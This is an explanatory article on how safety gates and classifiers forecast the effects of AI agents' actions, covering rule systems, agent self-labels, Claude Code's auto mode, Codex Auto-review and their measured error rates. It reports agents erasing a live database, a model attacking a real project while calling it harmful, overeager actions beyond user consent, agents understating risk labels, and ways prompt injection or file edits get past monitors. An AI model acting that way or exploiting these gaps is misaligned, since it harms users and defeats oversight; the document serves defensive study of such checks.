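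A client risks little by accepting a "destructive" label from an untrusted source, because it treats tools as destructive by default. A label improves on that default only when it makes the gate less cautious, so trust in the source matters only then. Companies that run their own servers can use labels to relax the gate. For other users, Hungerford and colleagues note that most clients treat installing a server as sufficient evidence of trust.

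A gate could check the label against the tool's behaviour. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tried this in a small test of eight real tools and a malicious variant of each that kept the original description and outward function. Descriptions alone could not separate the two groups, but when the system also traced the tools' calls to the operating system and observed their effects in mock runs, its rules classified 88% of the 16 tools correctly. Adding source code analysis exposed more risky behaviour but made the rules block more of the benign tools with powerful capabilities.

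### When web links deleted things

The web has long had a label much like `readOnlyHint`. Each browser request includes a method, such as GET, which asks for a page, or POST, which can submit a form. The HTTP standard defines GET as safe, meaning it should only retrieve information, and IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) still lists it as safe. A program can therefore forecast that following a link will change nothing, even on a site it has never seen.

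Google relied on this forecast in 2005 with Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching linked pages before the user clicked. Some sites had broken the convention by using ordinary links for "delete this" and "cancel that", so the program triggered those actions too. Jason Fried of the software company 37signals, quoted in Gruber (2005), said it also bypassed the "Are you sure?" prompts. According to Freitag's *Potential Problems with Google Web Accelerator*, 37signals found the cause after users reported that their pages in its Backpack application were "disappearing". eWeek also reported deleted accounts, and 37signals began blocking the program.

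The standard had never guaranteed that GET would have no effects, so the sites were not solely to blame. As Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, it said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" take actions other than retrieval, which allows for exceptions. An early text of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.1.1 Safe Methods*, states that nobody can ensure a server produces no side effects, and that users can't be held accountable for side effects they did not request. "Safe" was thus partly about responsibility, but Web Accelerator used it as a prediction. A gate needs a prediction, because assigning responsibility afterward doesn't restore a deleted page.

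A later version of the program apparently skipped links with variables, which contain a question mark, though Bicking was unsure whether this would be enough. The change replaced a rule about the method with a rule about the link's address. The program would still follow a deletion link without a question mark, and it would no longer speed up many harmless search links.

### Where a stored forecast holds

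Rules forecast well when a tool does one narrow thing, its parameters have a fixed meaning, and the call specifies the effect. The refund tool meets all these conditions. So does a tool that replaces one line of a file, if the forecast covers only the change to the file.

A rule can also look up a small part of the state. The command `rm build/old.o` names the file it will delete, but `build/` might be a symbolic link that points to a folder somewhere else. In one mode, Anthropic's coding agent can run `rm` inside the working folder without a permission prompt, and the software checks for such links first. Whoever wrote the rule still made the forecast in advance, but part of it depends on what the software finds when it checks.

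Fixed rules can predict some effects of a database query but not others. A rule that checks the query's text can distinguish a lookup from a command to drop a table, which a label on the whole tool cannot do. It can't predict how many rows a conditional deletion will remove, because that depends on what the table contains.

Rules do worst with commands that run other code, such as `make clean`. A rule that forecasts the usual effects of `make` permits `make clean` even when it would destroy the project, while a rule that forecasts the worst effects stops the agent from using `make` to compile anything. A rule could do better by reading the Makefile and following its commands, but it would then be analysing a program instead of reusing a stored forecast.

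### Rules first, then a model

CARE, the system that Liu and colleagues built, combines several kinds of rule and asks a language model about some of the uncertain cases. It first rewrites a shell command into a standard form without running it. If it can't parse a command that contains strong signs of danger, it refuses. Otherwise four checks each give the command a score from 0 to 1:

- The structure check looks for risky arrangements, such as one command handing text to another to execute.
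- The meaning check sorts the command into a class, such as reading, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and raises the score for risky options.
- The path check considers where the command acts. Reading a system file usually scores low and writing to one scores high, but any access to a file of secrets counts as risky.
- The pattern check compares the command with 139 rules, most of them from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

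CARE then combines the scores:

> score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure.

The system permits a command that scores below 0.15 and refuses one that scores 0.35 or more. No single check can reach 0.35, so a command with strong evidence from only one check falls between these thresholds. Further rules then refuse it if the evidence is strong enough, for example if the command writes to a protected path. The remaining commands go to a language model along with the evidence, and the model refuses if it is unsure.

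One test command set a script to run when the shell closed. The meaning check gave it 0.60 because it launched another command, and the other checks gave it 0. The total was 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18, in the middle band. No further rule applied, so CARE passed the command to the model, which correctly refused it.

On the 549 test commands, CARE consulted the model 23 times. The results with and without the model were:

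| Version | Dangerous commands stopped (of 220) | Safe commands blocked (of 329) | F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 167 (75.91%) | 6 (1.82%) | 84.99% | 0.34 ms |
| Rules and model | 167 (75.91%) | 3 (0.91%) | 85.64% | 2.32 ms |

F1 combines the share of dangerous commands that the gate stops with the share of its refusals that are correct. The model prevented the gate from refusing three harmless commands that copied files between machines, but this difference was too small to be statistically significant.

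The model could not have improved detection, because CARE sends it only the commands that the rules alone would block. All 53 missed commands scored below the 0.15 threshold, so they never reached the model. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 lets the rules stop 213 of the dangerous commands, but they then block 76 safe ones.

In another test, Liu and colleagues had a language model write 600 attack commands and ran them in an isolated environment. With no gate, 74.83% succeeded. The rules alone reduced this to 37.33%, but adding the same model as a judge raised it to 52.50%, because the model permitted commands that the rules had flagged. It may have permitted them because it had written them, but they did not test a judge from a different model family.

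The test set also contained a far higher share of dangerous commands than a typical working day would. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would block about 76 of them, miss 24 and also block about 90 safe commands, so most of the commands it blocked would be safe.

CARE evaluates each command separately, without access to the user's request or the earlier conversation. It therefore can't determine whether a command is within the scope of the request or detect harm spread over several steps. It resolves the paths in a command but does not read the Makefile, so its rules can't distinguish the harmless `make clean` from the destructive one.

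## The acting agent as the forecaster

The acting agent can see the workspace in which its action will run, while a person writing a fixed rule cannot. If the agent opened the Makefile earlier in the task, it has already read which folder the clean target deletes. It also has its plan and its history, so it can take into account that it exported a table before deleting it, or that the email it is about to send contains a customer's record. A separate forecaster would have to gather all this again, whereas asking the agent only adds a few words to its output.

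### Labels and questions

The most direct way to get the forecast is to make it part of the action. OpenHands, a toolkit for building software agents, adds a required field called `security_risk` to every tool that isn't read-only. When the agent writes a tool call, it fills in this field along with the other arguments. OpenHands' *Security*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, defines four levels and a default policy for when to ask the user:

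| Level | Meaning | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | Changes nothing | Reading or searching files | Runs |
| MEDIUM | Modifies user data | Editing files, API calls | Runs |
| HIGH | Dangerous operation | Deleting files, system commands | Asks the user |
| UNKNOWN | Risk not determined | Complex or ambiguous commands | Asks the user |

The agent produces the label in the same output as the action, so labeling needs no extra model call. A developer can require confirmation for MEDIUM actions too, or let UNKNOWN ones run. The developer can also rewrite the agent's instructions for choosing a level.

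Like MCP's annotations, a one-word label leaves out most of the information a gate needs. The definitions also sort actions mostly by type of operation, much as a fixed rule would. The documentation's own example labels `rm -rf /tmp/cache` HIGH, although deleting a temporary cache rarely does much harm. API calls are MEDIUM, so an agent that followed the definitions literally could pay an invoice through an API without asking. The agent's knowledge of the workspace improves the label only when the agent uses that knowledge to depart from the definitions.

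An agent can also decide for itself when to stop and ask. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a paper on letting agents quit for safety, grades agents partly on this. Its rubric awards 3 points when the agent's tool calls have almost no chance of a risky outcome. An agent that makes risky calls without the user's permission gets fewer points, down to 0 if severe harm is likely. The weakness of leaving this decision to the agent is that the gate receives no forecast when the agent carries on. The gate has to treat the lack of a question as a prediction that nothing serious will happen, even if the agent never considered the consequences.

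### Agents with a simulator

A more thorough method is to let the agent try an action in a simulator before taking it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) tested how well nine models that process both images and text use a simulator this way. Four of the tasks required a series of actions: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, walking to a target through a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. At each step the agent chose an action and decided whether to take it for real or in the simulator. The simulator for these tasks was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

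The researchers compared runs in which the agent could use the simulator with runs in which it didn't know that one existed. The second column below gives the share of cases in which the agent used the simulator at least once:

| Model | Used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
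| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available, and the two that improved gained only one or two percentage points. Qian and colleagues conclude that larger models are less likely to simulate. Both pairs of GPT models fit this pattern, but the other families fit it less well. Maverick, the larger Llama model, used the simulator almost every time and had the largest drop in performance, while the smallest Qwen model hardly used it.

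The same models also answered questions about pictures, with a video generator available as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, the Llama models used it in just over a third of cases, and accuracy barely changed for any model.

When the instructions required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four action tasks, and by more than when simulation was optional. Some agents kept replanning after each simulated result without making progress. Others misread the simulator's output. Agents that simulated more often succeeded less often, though this may be partly because harder cases prompted more simulation.

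These results measure task completion, but a gate could accept an agent that finished fewer tasks if it also did less damage. The frozen lake task is closest to a gate's problem because a fall ends the attempt. On that task, four models did better with the simulator, four did worse and one stayed the same. GPT-5 rose from 77% to 89%, but the largest Qwen model fell from 61% to 45%. The two GPT-5 models were the newest in the study and the only ones whose average improved, so later models may well be better at using a simulator. In the meantime, a gate can run the simulation and judge the result itself, without feeding it back into the agent's planning.

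### When the forecast repeats the mistake

When an agent causes harm by accident, it is often because it believes something false. If the agent has to predict what its action will do before the action is permitted, it bases the prediction on the same false belief.

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands by itself. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report based on the developer's post, the agent was using Prisma, a program that manages the structure of databases, and ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a structure. One option of this command takes the address of a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds from a folder of past changes, but the agent supplied the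 address of the live database.

Prisma reset all 22 tables, including those holding users and reviews. The folder was out of date, so two of the tables disappeared entirely. A few minutes later the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer it had destroyed the database. Much of the data was recoverable from backups and other sources.

Antipov's explanation is that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. An agent with that belief could have correctly forecast that the command would erase the shadow database, and also predicted that the loss would not matter. Anthropic calls such cases honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example because it thinks a shared resource exists only for testing. A simulator may not expose the mistake either. On the picture questions, Qian and colleagues found that agents mostly used the simulator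 to confirm a guess they had already made. When the guess was wrong, the simulator could return a plausible picture that agreed with it.

In an invented example, 10 of an agent's proposed actions would do harm because the agent believes something false. If the agent's own check misses 90% of them, it lets 9 through, while an independent check that misses 30% lets through only 3. Using both would let through 2.7 on average if their misses are unrelated, so the self-check adds very little to the independent check.

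A self-check can score very well on a test while missing most of the actions that rest on a false belief. If 10 of 1,000 actions rest on one, and the self-check catches 1 of them and correctly clears the other 990 actions, it is right 99.1% of the time. The important measure is how often it misses the false-belief actions, which here is 9 times out of 10. A test made up of obviously dangerous commands won't measure this, because the agent has no false belief about those.

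One argument for asking the agent is that the question may prompt it to check again. The agent in July discovered its error within minutes once it checked, and the same check before the command might have prevented the loss. The 90% in the example should therefore fall if the gate makes the agent reread the relevant settings instead of answering from memory. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents simulate several rival guesses and keep the one that best fits what they observe. An agent that seriously considered that the database might be live would have had a reason to look for real users in it.

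A second forecaster is not automatically independent either. If a settings file wrongly describes the live database as a test one, every forecaster that relies on the file will make the same mistake.

### Reasons to understate the danger

The agent's answer also determines whether it can continue. In OpenHands, a call the agent labels LOW runs, while one it labels HIGH is paused and may be refused. Training an agent mainly to finish its tasks could unintentionally favour LOW labels. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier because a persuasive explanation could get a bad action approved.

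Outsiders can influence the label too. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* includes a demonstration script that asks the agent to print "hello world" and mark the action as high-risk, which should trigger the confirmation prompt. If a request can raise the label, an instruction hidden in a web page might lower the label on a deletion. According to the same documentation, outsiders can manipulate the model, and encoding tricks can hide a dangerous command from it.

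As a remedy, OpenHands can combine the agent's label with fixed rules and use the highest level that any of them returns. The gate asks the user if either the agent or a rule rates a command HIGH, even when the other rates it lower. The agent's label can therefore add a warning, but it can't cancel one that a rule has raised.

By default, however, the combination ignores UNKNOWN whenever another source returns a definite level. If the rules return UNKNOWN for a complicated command and the agent labels it LOW, the combined level is LOW and the command runs, although the rules alone would have led to a confirmation prompt. Developers can prevent this with a stricter setting that asks the user whenever any source returns UNKNOWN.

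### Forecasting harm without refraining

An agent may correctly forecast that an action will cause harm and still take it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found this when it investigated a cybersecurity test from July 2026, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces the investigation, and a longer report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiments.

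The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, with added facts indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue from that summary or asked it about the attack. As they added more facts, the model more often said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked just as often. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they called the attack harmful. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded.

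This is a strong reason not to rely on an agent to pause on its own. It also means that tests should score an agent's forecast and its conduct separately, as *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The method cuts off a recorded run at a risky decision and asks the model for its next thought and action. Judges then score whether the thought recognises the risk and, separately, whether the action is safe. The scenarios vary, for example, in the scale of the harm and whether anyone can reverse it. Some come in pairs that share a goal but include a safe way to reach it in only one scenario, so an agent that refuses everything doesn't score well.

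In the AISI finding, the models' answers were better than their conduct. This is encouraging for a gate, which needs the agent only to answer accurately because it can block the action itself. The gate could ask the agent, in a separate call with the same context, whether the action would do harm, and block it if the agent says yes. A label like OpenHands' may not work as well, because the agent writes it while carrying out the task, which is when these models went wrong. The separate call loses some of the savings from asking the agent, but it still reuses the existing context.

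The answers might not stay accurate once they had consequences. In these experiments the question and the attack were in separate branches, so no answer could stop the model from finishing its task. A gate that blocked actions based on the answers would give an agent the same reason to understate the danger as a risk label does.

### Claims a gate can check

The agent's forecast is most useful when the gate can check it. The agent should provide evidence when it predicts that an action is safe. A warning needs little proof, because acting on a false one usually leads only to an extra prompt or a second attempt. For `make clean`, the agent could state that the command deletes only `build/` and point to the line of the Makefile that does it. Reading that line is far less work for the gate than searching the project for everything the command might do. For the Prisma command, the agent would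 have to state which database it was about to use as the shadow and how it had identified it. Ordinary software could then compare that database's address with the one in the live site's settings, and the match would have exposed the mistake.

Such evidence is better at showing that an effect will occur than at ruling out others. The line in the Makefile may delete only `build/` while the next line runs a script that deletes something else. The gate can handle many of these cases by enforcing the forecast as a limit, as it can with running time. If the agent forecasts that a command will change only `build/`, the gate can run the command with permission to write only in that folder. In the workspace where "clean" deletes the source code, the command fails and leaves `src/` intact. An agent gains nothing by understating what a command will change, because the command can't change anything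 the forecast left out.

The limit doesn't help when the agent is mistaken about the thing it names. If the agent had declared that Prisma would change only the database at the address it supplied, the declaration would have been true, and a gate that enforced it would have let Prisma erase the live site's data. To prevent that, the gate has to check another source to determine which database is at that address.

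## A separate classifier as the forecaster

A gate can avoid depending on the acting agent's beliefs and incentives by leaving the decision to a different model. This classifier receives the user's request, part of the session's history and the proposed action, and returns a verdict of "allow" or "block". To get the verdict right, it has to predict what the action will do, and assess how much that matters and whether the user agreed to it. It outputs only the verdict, so the forecast stays implicit.

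An implicit forecast is hard to check. If a classifier permits `make clean` in the workspace where the command deletes the source code, it may have failed to predict the deletion, or it may have predicted the deletion and judged that the user wanted it. The two cases need different remedies but produce the same verdict. The gate also can't enforce an implicit forecast as a limit, whereas it could enforce the agent's statement that a command would change only `build/`.

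Some guards write the forecast down. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each tool call as a record that includes the call's target, its expected effect and the document or message that prompted it. The guard then checks separately whether the user's task or a trusted policy covers that effect. Its risk estimate can make the guard stricter but can't permit an action that the task doesn't cover. In a test with 91 attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the guard reduced the share that succeeded from 36.3% to 5.5%. This result measures the guard as a whole, so it doesn't show how accurately the guard predicted effects.

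Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps the forecast implicit, and Anthropic has published both its design and its error rates.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24, 2026, as Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It is now the starting mode for new terminal sessions. Many actions never reach the classifier, because auto mode first sorts them into three tiers:

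- Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, on the grounds that the user can review them later through version control.
- The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

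The classifier works in two stages. In the fast stage, the model answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. The action runs if the model allows it; otherwise, the same model considers the same input again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the fast stage.

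Anthropic instructs the classifier to evaluate an action's real effect, whatever the command looks like. A chain of commands joined by `&&` counts as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must evaluate the script's contents. The classifier compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for.

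When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue, so a false block usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The design can run on different models. It first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Wu and colleagues ran it on GPT-5.6 Luna when they compared it with trial runs.

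### What the classifier doesn't receive

In the original design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's prose and the tool results.

If the classifier doesn't see the agent's prose, the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, but the classifier also misses true explanations, such as the agent's evidence that a job belongs to the user.

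Removing the tool results protects against prompt injection, in which somebody hijacks the agent by planting instructions in a file or web page. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to. The classifier receives the user's request and the attempted transfer but not the file, and nothing in the request covers the transfer. But without the tool results, the classifier also can't trace where the agent's information came from. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list of jobs or made it up.

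In Anthropic's tests, adding both the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing. This comparison doesn't show whether adding only the tool results would help. Giving the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages, produced the fewest false allows, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

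Without the tool results, the classifier may be unable to predict what `make clean` will delete. If the agent wrote the Makefile during the session, the contents are in one of its tool calls, and the classifier can use them to determine what the command will delete. If the Makefile was already there, its contents appear only in a tool result, if at all, so the classifier has the same evidence in the harmless workspace as in the destructive one.

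### How often it is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic tested the classifier on three samples. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user would have approved. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | Ordinary calls blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions allowed (52) | Synthetic leaks allowed (1,000) |
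|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for accidents and also the least certain. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterward, so the sample leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

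What these rates mean in practice depends on how many actions are dangerous. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 are. With both stages, 17% of the 50 get through, which is 8.5 on average, and the gate blocks 0.4% of the 9,950 harmless actions, or about 40. The same calculation for the fast stage alone gives a very different balance:

| | Dangerous actions allowed | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
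|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 3.3 | 46.7 | 846 | 5% |
| Both stages | 8.5 | 41.5 | 40 | 51% |

The reasoning stage prevents about 806 false blocks but lets through about five more dangerous actions, or one for every 155 false blocks prevented. If only 5 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the full system would still block about 40 harmless actions and only about 4 dangerous ones, so about nine in ten blocks would be mistakes.

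The 50 in this calculation is only an assumption. The false-block rate comes from ordinary work, but the false-allow rate comes from 52 selected cases that may not resemble the dangerous actions in that work.

### When the forecast is right and the permission is wrong

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly forecast what the action would do but misjudged whether the user had authorized it. In one example, the user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project), and the agent tries a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. The classifier recognizes the force-push but treats the request as permission for it. It can also treat the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

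Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that gained more than it cost.

However, we can't conclude that forecasting errors are rare. The classifier can tell from the command alone that a force-push or a deletion is dangerous. People are also more likely to notice and report such an action than one whose harm is hidden in a script, so the sample may contain too few cases like `make clean`.

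Anthropic's current documentation defines consent much more exactly. A user's message clears a block on a destructive action only if it names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push will overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action, while a prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it. The classifier rereads the conversation for these prohibitions each time, so it can miss one if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message.

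A direct instruction from the user still strongly influences what auto mode allows. *Ajar* (2026), a test of several defenses for AI agents, got Claude to propose specific tool calls by putting instructions in the system prompt, the standing text a developer supplies. Auto mode blocked some of these calls. When the instructions were in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call presented to it.

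That is sensible if the user understands the command. But somebody who types "run `make clean`" in the destructive workspace doesn't know what the command will do. A classifier that accepts the request as consent will let the command delete the source code. The user never agreed to that, and the classifier misses it because it hasn't forecast the deletion. Anthropic designed its auto mode classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

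### Compared with people

A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions may still be safer than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on this with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, but the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

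The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% early on and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Human review added very little to the classifier. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people too.

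The experiment favoured the classifier in some ways. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and a developer might read a prompt about a live database more carefully than they did. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment barely tested cases where it was unclear what the user had consented to, which accounted for most of the misses Anthropic examined.

Results from real use were similar. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. A model graded the harm. Users chose auto mode themselves at that time, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

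### Supplying some of the missing state

Between March and August, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the workspace. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

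The miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that drop could come from tuning to the attacks Apollo had shared, but the improvement carried over to unseen attacks. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old version had missed, though it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to additional context. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code now runs `git status` and reports to the classifier whether there is any. The classifier also receives information about whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination, since the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

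Ordinary software gathers these facts and passes on only a few words, so an attacker can insert far less text than with full tool results. But somebody has to decide in advance which facts matter for which commands. The software runs `git status` when it recognises a command that may discard work. The danger is visible in the text of Anthropic's examples, `git reset --hard` and `rm -rf`, but not in the text of `make clean`.

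If the agent tries to delete a folder whose location is in a variable, auto mode's classifier blocks the command unless the visible record shows the variable's value. The agent can try again with the full path written out. This would help in a case like the unset `GITHUB_WORKSPACE` variable, because the agent would have to find out that the variable was empty before it could write the path. It wouldn't help if the deletion were inside a script that the classifier couldn't read.

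### When the right and wrong targets look alike

The highest error rates for auto mode come from a study done outside Anthropic, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode in April on requests that were deliberately vague about their targets. They wrote 128 prompts for deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit the instruction was, how many targets it could match and how much was at stake. An explicit prompt might be "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", while a vaguer one might be a comment that "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets could use attention.

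For each prompt, fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did the work in an isolated container with auto mode on. Another Claude model judged whether each action stayed within the authorised targets, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 actions. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

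| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The file edits expose a weakness in the tiers. The test environment kept its list of jobs in `jobs.json`, inside the project folder. The classifier blocked the agent when it ran `scancel job-dev-4819-x` to cancel a job it had no authority over, but nothing checked the agent's edit when it removed the same job from `jobs.json`. The agent often couldn't find the usual command, so it edited the file instead, without trying to evade the gate.

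The rule that exempts file edits depends on a forecast that an edit inside the project will affect only the project and can be reversed with version control. This is true of most source code but not of files that control something outside the project. In the test, the forecast was especially damaging for the deletion of stored files, where auto mode allowed 92.9% of unsafe actions. Real services usually keep their lists of stored files on a server, so such edits may be less common in practice, although settings files that control live systems are a realistic exception.

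The 70.3% is harder to dismiss, because the classifier did evaluate those actions. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when it described a group of targets in the vaguest terms. They suggest that the classifier reacts to the size of an operation and doesn't really check whether each target belongs to the user, so it would be more likely to flag deleting ten of a colleague's branches at once than deleting one. The mix of tasks accounts for part of the difference in miss rates, since the pattern was weaker within each kind of task.

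Checking the targets would often require facts that Anthropic withholds from the classifier. The agent may learn who owns a job by listing the jobs on the cluster, but that list is a tool result, which the classifier doesn't see. The classifier can forecast that the command will cancel a certain job but has no way to find out whose job it is.

These rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected cases in which an agent overstepped by accident during normal work, while Ji and colleagues placed forbidden targets right beside permitted ones and made the requests vague. More than half of the actions in their test were unsafe, which would be very unusual in normal work. Ji and colleagues say that the two rates are not directly comparable. Their results help show how the classifier handles ambiguous targets, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a typical user will suffer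 a loss.

Even in this test, the share of tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 29.7% with no gate to 32.8% with auto mode. The share rose for only one kind of work, restarting services, where it went from 43.8% to 59.4%.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. Its rules now block deleting a stored resource that the agent didn't create in the session, unless a more specific rule applies or the user named the resource. They also block changes on a shared cluster that affect more than what the user named. The classifier can check much of this from the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls, without information about who owns each resource. Most edits inside the project folder still don't go through the classifier.

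### A reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it reviews only requests to go beyond the limits of a sandbox. By default, the sandbox lets Codex read files, edit the workspace and run local commands without network access. The user reviews requests to exceed these limits unless Auto-review is turned on, in which case a separate agent decides.

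*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. The remaining 0.9% is a rough upper limit on false blocks among reviewed requests, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. Auto-review let through 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's corresponding figure was 17%, but it came from real cases, which may be harder to recognise than synthetic ones.

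OpenAI's Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough, and researchers often agreed. Some apparent false allows may therefore be disagreements about how much an effect matters rather than forecasting errors.

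The reviewer also gets more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also run its own read-only checks, so it could open a Makefile or look up who owns a job before deciding, though it rarely runs such checks.

Giving the reviewer more information also gives attackers more ways to manipulate it. In some cases, OpenAI's testers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model in July 2026. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

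Much of that difference came from the models. With no gate, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, and Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

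Neither design handles the destructive `make clean` well. Claude Code's classifier receives the command but not the contents of a Makefile that already existed. Codex's reviewer could read the Makefile, but the command would normally run without review because the `src/` directory it deletes is inside the workspace, where the sandbox allows the agent to change files.

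## Models that write out the predicted result

A world model can write out what the action will do, and the gate can then evaluate that prediction instead of relying on a classifier's implicit forecast.

Imgrund and colleagues describe the prediction step with a formula:

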